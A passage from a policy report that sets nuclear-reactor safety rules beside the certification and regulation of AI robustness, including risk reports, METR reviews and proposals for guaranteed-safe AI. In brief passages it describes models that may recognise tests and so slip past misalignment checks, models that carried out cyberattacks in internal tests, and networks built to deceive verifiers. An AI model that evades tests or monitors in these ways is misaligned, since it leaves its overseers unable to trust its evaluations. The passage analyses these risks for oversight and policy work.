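From 1974, US rules required power companies to calculate, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, what would happen to a reactor that lost its cooling water. Later research showed that the calculated temperatures were far too high. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept this cautious method as an option but also began to accept realistic best estimates, provided companies stated the uncertainty.

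### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

Reactor fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to cool the core before the cladding overheats. US rules limit the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and its oxidation to 17%. The NRC's advisory committee confirmed in a 1988 letter that the new rule would keep both limits. Operators can't break pipes in working plants to check that they meet the limits, so they have to calculate.

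Appendix K to the rules prescribed the calculation and required pessimistic assumptions at many steps. Operators had to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power or more, which the NRC (1999) describes as an allowance for uncertainties such as instrument error. They also had to add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that radioactive decay produces after shutdown. If the calculated temperature was still below the limit, the real one should be too, so the result served the same purpose as a certificate. But it rested on engineering judgement instead of a proof, and at first nobody knew how far it overestimated the real temperature.

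By 1988 experiments had shown that the cladding in a real accident would be much cooler than the prescribed method indicated, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (1988). The method's pessimism kept some reactors below the power they could safely produce, and a 5% increase in power was worth between $18 million and $127 million per plant. It could also reduce safety by limiting how engineers arranged the fuel. With more freedom, they could expose the wall of the reactor vessel to fewer neutrons, which make the steel brittle.

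Under the new option, an operator uses a realistic model, compares it with experiments, estimates the uncertainty and shows that the plant would very probably stay within the limits. The NRC accepts this as shown if the 95th percentile of the calculated temperature is below the limit. Suppose the prescribed method gives 2,150°F for a plant, while a realistic model gives 1,500°F with a 95th percentile of 1,800°F. The margin below the 2,200°F limit grows from 50 to 400 degrees without any change to the plant, and the operator may use some of it to raise the power.

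One member of the public objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The Commission replied that the margins exist because of uncertainty and can shrink as it does, and that the effort spent on unnecessary margin could improve safety elsewhere. It also argued that large pipe breaks are so improbable that the choice of method hardly affects the risk to the public. This last argument does not apply to an AI system under attack, because an attacker can deliberately cause an otherwise improbable event.

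### The safeguards that remained

The new rule kept the same temperature limit but changed how operators could show that they met it. Switching was optional, and twelve years later most evaluations still used Appendix K, according to the NRC.

The rule also required operators to report errors in their calculations. If correcting an error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, the operator has 30 days to report it. Companies asked the Commission to limit this to errors that had made the plant look safer than it was. It refused, because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. Operators must also add the sizes of errors together rather than let them cancel out, so if one error raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, they count as 80°F and the operator has to report them within 30 days.

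The Dougall–Rohsenow formula estimates how fast hot cladding loses heat to steam and water. In some conditions it overestimates the cooling, which makes the fuel look safer than it is. The Commission knew this but let operators keep the formula in models it had already approved, because comparisons with its own best-estimate programs showed that those models were still very pessimistic overall. As a safeguard, the permission ends once other changes to a model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, since the remaining pessimism may then no longer cover the error.

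Here slack did protect against a mistake, because the Commission had measured the slack by an independent method and because the mistake and the slack affected the same temperature. Neither condition usually holds for an AI certificate. The slack of a large network is unknown, and many of the failures described earlier, such as a rotated picture or a wrong label, are unrelated to the certified radius.

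The reform's main weakness was its vagueness about how cautious the new estimates had to be. A branch chief at the NRC warned that the draft rule did not indicate the required degree of conservatism, so reviews would be "ad hoc which is unacceptable". The final rule requires only "a high level of probability", and the 95th percentile appears in the accompanying explanation. In NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*, a later discussion of changes to Appendix K, advisers were still asking for words such as "conservative" and "margin" to be defined more quantitatively.

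A percentile is also more suitable for pipes than for AI systems that someone may attack. If an image classifier fails on 5% of disturbances, an attacker who can find those disturbances will use only them.

### What AI rules ask for

The main European texts on AI mention robustness often, but none of them requires a certificate.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lives. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation radius and no minimum accuracy under attack. Other articles require providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, and to state the tested level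 of robustness in the instructions. Testing is enough, though a provider may offer a proof as additional evidence.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply once the European Commission publishes the standard's reference. The two bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing later dates. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" robustness means.

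The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to state a property, define the set of inputs and choose among techniques, including several of the kinds described in this report. It does not set a minimum robustness radius, so a developer could follow it carefully and still prove very little.

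The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further in its guidance for machine learning that assists or works alongside people. It asks applicants to define a system's operating conditions and to verify that the trained model is stable across them and robust in adverse conditions. Formal methods and testing can both provide this evidence. EASA also asks for quantified generalisation bounds. For neural networks, these are usually much looser than a bound obtained by testing the model on data not used in training, so an applicant who supplies both should state which one the safety argument relies on.

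Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models decide in advance what level of risk from their most capable models is acceptable, and then apply a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for improvements made after testing, and for people getting round the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

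| Text | Status | Required level of robustness | Accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | binding, from the dates above | "appropriate" | testing; proof optional |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | voluntary | none | proof |
| EASA guidance | guidance | proposed by the applicant | testing or proof |
| Code of practice | voluntary | risk limit and margin set by the developer | tests and other evidence |

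The code's margin is harder to check than the one in Appendix K, where anyone could check whether an operator had assumed 102% power. When a developer judges that a risk is "low" and adds an unquantified margin, a reviewer has no number to check and may not be able to tell whether the developer applied any margin.

### Risk reports at frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models have no certificates for them and instead publish risk reports, which resemble safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can draw on proofs, tests, operating experience and expert judgement.

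A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and present in all contexts is "very unlikely". In each of four supporting claims, the report rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These four claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of the current models, and tests of how those models behave.

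Four moderate pieces of evidence provide weaker support together if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 50% chance of passing each of four checks, while an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model's results on the checks are independent, passing all four lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.7%. If a misaligned model that passes one check passes them all, the chance falls only to 5.3%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could cause several checks to miss misalignment together.

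In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

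The conclusion may be right today and still give little assurance about the next model, because a model that is safe because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as its capabilities grow. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, though it made no redactions.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised a similar rating from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Some of the change may also reflect newer models.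 A judgement like this may have to rise when new evidence arrives, whereas a correct upper bound on a fixed system never does.

The section on automated research shows how hard it is to apply a threshold without an exact measurement. The threshold is AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged it had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had earlier concluded that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

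Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A certificate is easier to check, because anyone with the network and a verifier can repeat the proof without trusting the developer's judgement. But if the developer keeps the network secret too, only a regulator or evaluator with access to it can repeat the proof.

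### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does not.

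For an electricity grid, the world model would describe power lines, generators and demand, and the specification would set limits on voltage and load. A capable but untrusted AI could propose a plan for the next hour, and a simpler program would approve the plan only if it came with a valid proof that the plan stays within those limits. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple, to develop this kind of gatekeeper.

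The most serious objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that nobody can model that world well enough to support strong guarantees about the most important threats. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body.

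Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen, just as an interval has to contain every value a network can produce. But allowing for more than will happen again introduces slack. Suppose demand on a grid will be between 35 and 42 gigawatts, but the model allows anything from 30 to 50. The operator then has to prove that its plan can supply 50, so it keeps at least 8 gigawatts of capacity ready that nobody will use. If the modellers narrow the range to between 34 and 43 and demand unexpectedly reaches 45, the proof no longer applies. The reply therefore works well where people understand the range of possible conditions, but badly for the human body or society, where a range wide enough to be safe might rule out almost every action.

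Specifications are also difficult to write. Engineers can write down a limit on voltage, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that covers manipulation, loss of privacy or a slow decline in public trust. A gatekeeper that reliably enforces a few narrow limits is useful even without such a definition. But its guarantee covers only those limits, and the phrase "guaranteed safe" encourages people to assume it covers more. For example, a plan that keeps every voltage within bounds could still cut off power to a hospital if the specification omits hospitals.

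Scale is a smaller problem for this proposal than for certifying large networks directly. Even very small transformers are still hard to verify, so a proof about every possible output of a frontier model is far out of reach. The gatekeeper instead checks each plan after the AI has produced it, and a short program or a timetable for generators is much easier to verify than the network that produced it. AI systems can also now write long computer-checked proofs, so proving is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But measurements are still needed, because a flawless proof based on a poor model of the grid is unreliable.

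The approach is therefore most promising for systems with a clear physical or digital boundary. An assistant that talks freely with millions of people has no such boundary, because the effects of its words depend on what those people do next.

### What a certified threshold would reward

A regulator might like certificates because a number is easy to enforce. A rule could require a classifier to have a certified accuracy of at least 60% at a stated radius. As the previous section explained, a failure to certify may be weak evidence that a system is unsafe, so such a rule would reject some safe systems. It would also influence which systems developers build.

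Developers would have a reason to prefer models that are easy to prove robust, which are usually less accurate in ordinary use. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs is under the worst permitted attack, the overall accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{ordinary accuracy} + q \times \text{worst-case accuracy}.$$

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the provable student network of Melis and colleagues would be more accurate than its teacher only if attackers altered more than about 36% of all inputs, even assuming that every attack on the teacher succeeded. At 2/255, where the student loses less ordinary accuracy, the threshold is 13%. If the teacher's worst-case accuracy is above zero, as it may well be, these thresholds are higher.

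Average accuracy is the wrong measure where a single successful attack does great damage, as with a system that guards a building. High certified accuracy is more useful there, but modest certified accuracy helps little, because an attacker who can choose the image will avoid the 36% on which the student has a certificate. A threshold of this kind is most useful when attackers are common but have to work with whatever inputs come along, or when certified accuracy is close to 100%.

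A threshold also gives developers a reason to choose disturbances that are easy to withstand. If the rule lets them choose the threat model, they can certify a camera against movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. If the rule fixes a pixel radius, they can meet it and neglect rotation, rain and new sensors, which it doesn't cover. If the rule counts stable answers without requiring them to be correct, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input would pass.

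Regulators can prevent the crudest of these problems by specifying the threat model themselves and requiring certified accuracy on images they keep secret. But they then have to decide which disturbances matter, and their choice can become outdated. Attackers can also read the rule and will concentrate on whatever it leaves out.

Cullen and colleagues worry most that a company believing it has a guarantee against adversarial examples may see no need for other defences. The certificate doesn't cover attacks that implant hidden behaviour during training or steal the model, and it usually doesn't cover rotations of the input. If the company then drops its monitoring or human checks, the certificate has made the whole system less safe, even though it is correct.

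They also suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and useful information from current certification methods. This goes too far, because if the verifier is loose, a company that sent every uncertified input to a human reviewer might find most of them harmless.

### What caution buys

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the problems of relying on tests. A company that must show high accuracy under attack benefits if the attack is weak. Without cheating, it can stop looking for stronger attacks once the result is good enough, or choose a standard attack that happens to work badly on its model. Even researchers with no licence at stake often test with attacks that are too weak. In the re-evaluations described at the start of this report, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of almost every model below its published figure.

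A company that must reach a certified figure has good reason to use the best verifier it can find, because a weak verifier proves less than a strong one. Carelessness therefore usually makes its model look worse. The exceptions are faulty verifiers and networks built to deceive them. A regulator can reduce these risks by checking the proof with a different tool on the hardware the company will use. The Federal Register gives the same advice for reactors. After twenty years of experience, the Commission considered independent analysis with independent methods the most effective way to review a company's calculations.

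Certificates also remain valid when attackers improve. A test result from 2026 reflects the attacks known in 2026, and nobody can say how much lower it would be against those of 2030. If the proof is correct and the model stays the same, a model with a certified accuracy of 65% will still get at least 65% of the same images right under any attack that uses the certified disturbances. This matters most for products that are hard to update, such as equipment with a service life of twenty years. If an attacker finds a new kind of disturbance, the certificate is still true but doesn't cover that attack.

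### Four ways to use a certificate in a rule

Suppose a regulator requires classifiers to be correct on at least 60% of images under the worst disturbance within a stated pixel radius. Four hypothetical companies apply. The last column shows the true worst-case accuracy, which nobody would know in practice.

| System | Ordinary | Under the company's attack | Certified | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
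| A | 80% | 68% | 65% | 66% |
| B | 89% | 72% | 5% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 71% | 5% | 20% |
| D | 81% | 69% | 66% | 67% |

System D has one more fault, which is that it misreads most pictures rotated by a few degrees.

A threshold on the certified figure approves A and D and rejects B and C. It correctly rejects C, which a rule based on the companies' own tests would have approved. But it also rejects B, which has the highest worst-case accuracy of the four, and approves D without anyone learning about the rotated pictures.

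A regulator can treat B and C less crudely by combining the bound with a test result. It approves a system if its certified accuracy is at least 60%, rejects it if its accuracy under attack is below 60%, and investigates everything in between. An independent team then attacks B and C. If the team is good, it pushes C's accuracy below 60% but not B's. The investigation takes time and skill and still leaves B without a proof, so the rule needs a default for unresolved cases. If the default is rejection, B is rejected, as it would be under a simple threshold. If the default is approval, the regulator relies on testing for exactly those systems that nobody can verify. The default should depend on the harm a wrong approval could do, and the regulator should announce it before applications arrive.

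Disclosure leaves the decision to the buyer. The regulator requires each company to publish its certified accuracy, its accuracy under attack and the disturbances that both figures cover. Buyers still don't know the true worst-case accuracy, but they can see that it lies between 65% and 68% for A and could be almost anywhere between 5% and 72% for B and C. A buyer who expects rotated pictures can also see that D's figures cover only pixel changes. Many buyers will not know how to read such a label, and some will mistake 72% for the accuracy they should expect. Weak attacks would still make a company's figures look better, so an independent laboratory should run the attacks. Disclosure costs little and suits expert buyers, such as a car manufacturer choosing a camera system, but it does not protect people who have no say in the purchase.

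In a safety case, the certificate supports one step of a larger argument. Company D would have to list the disturbances its product will meet, and its pixel certificate would cover only one of them. A reviewer would ask for evidence about rotation and would probably find the fault. Company B could argue that independent attacks, a human check on doubtful images and a limit on what the classifier controls make up for the missing proof. This design is the most flexible and the most likely to consider the whole system, but it also depends most on judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues found a long and detailed argument inadequate even though they agreed with its conclusion, and a less experienced reviewer might have accepted it. A regulator who approves safety cases therefore needs the right to see the evidence and staff who can challenge the argument.

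The choice among these designs should depend on how well verification works for the system. Verifiers settled every competition case for the small collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and a property that engineers can state exactly. A certified threshold is reasonable there, because a safe network would rarely fail it. For image classifiers, where verifiers cannot settle many cases, combining the bound with an independent attack rejects fewer good systems. For language models and agents, a certificate can cover only a component, such as the check on a payment's account number, and the rest of the argument needs other evidence.

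The reactor rules suggest how to manage certificates over time, whichever design a regulator chooses. The required level of safety should stay fixed when the method of proof improves, unless the regulator openly changes it. If the old requirement was strict only because verifiers were loose, a better verifier will let weaker systems through, and someone should check for this beforehand. Companies should also report any correction that changes a certified figure by more than a set amount, up or down, and should not let one error offset another. For a certificate with a required radius of 0.5, the regulator might set that amount at 0.05. The threshold would be a judgement, as the NRC admitted its 50°F was, but everyone would know it in advance.
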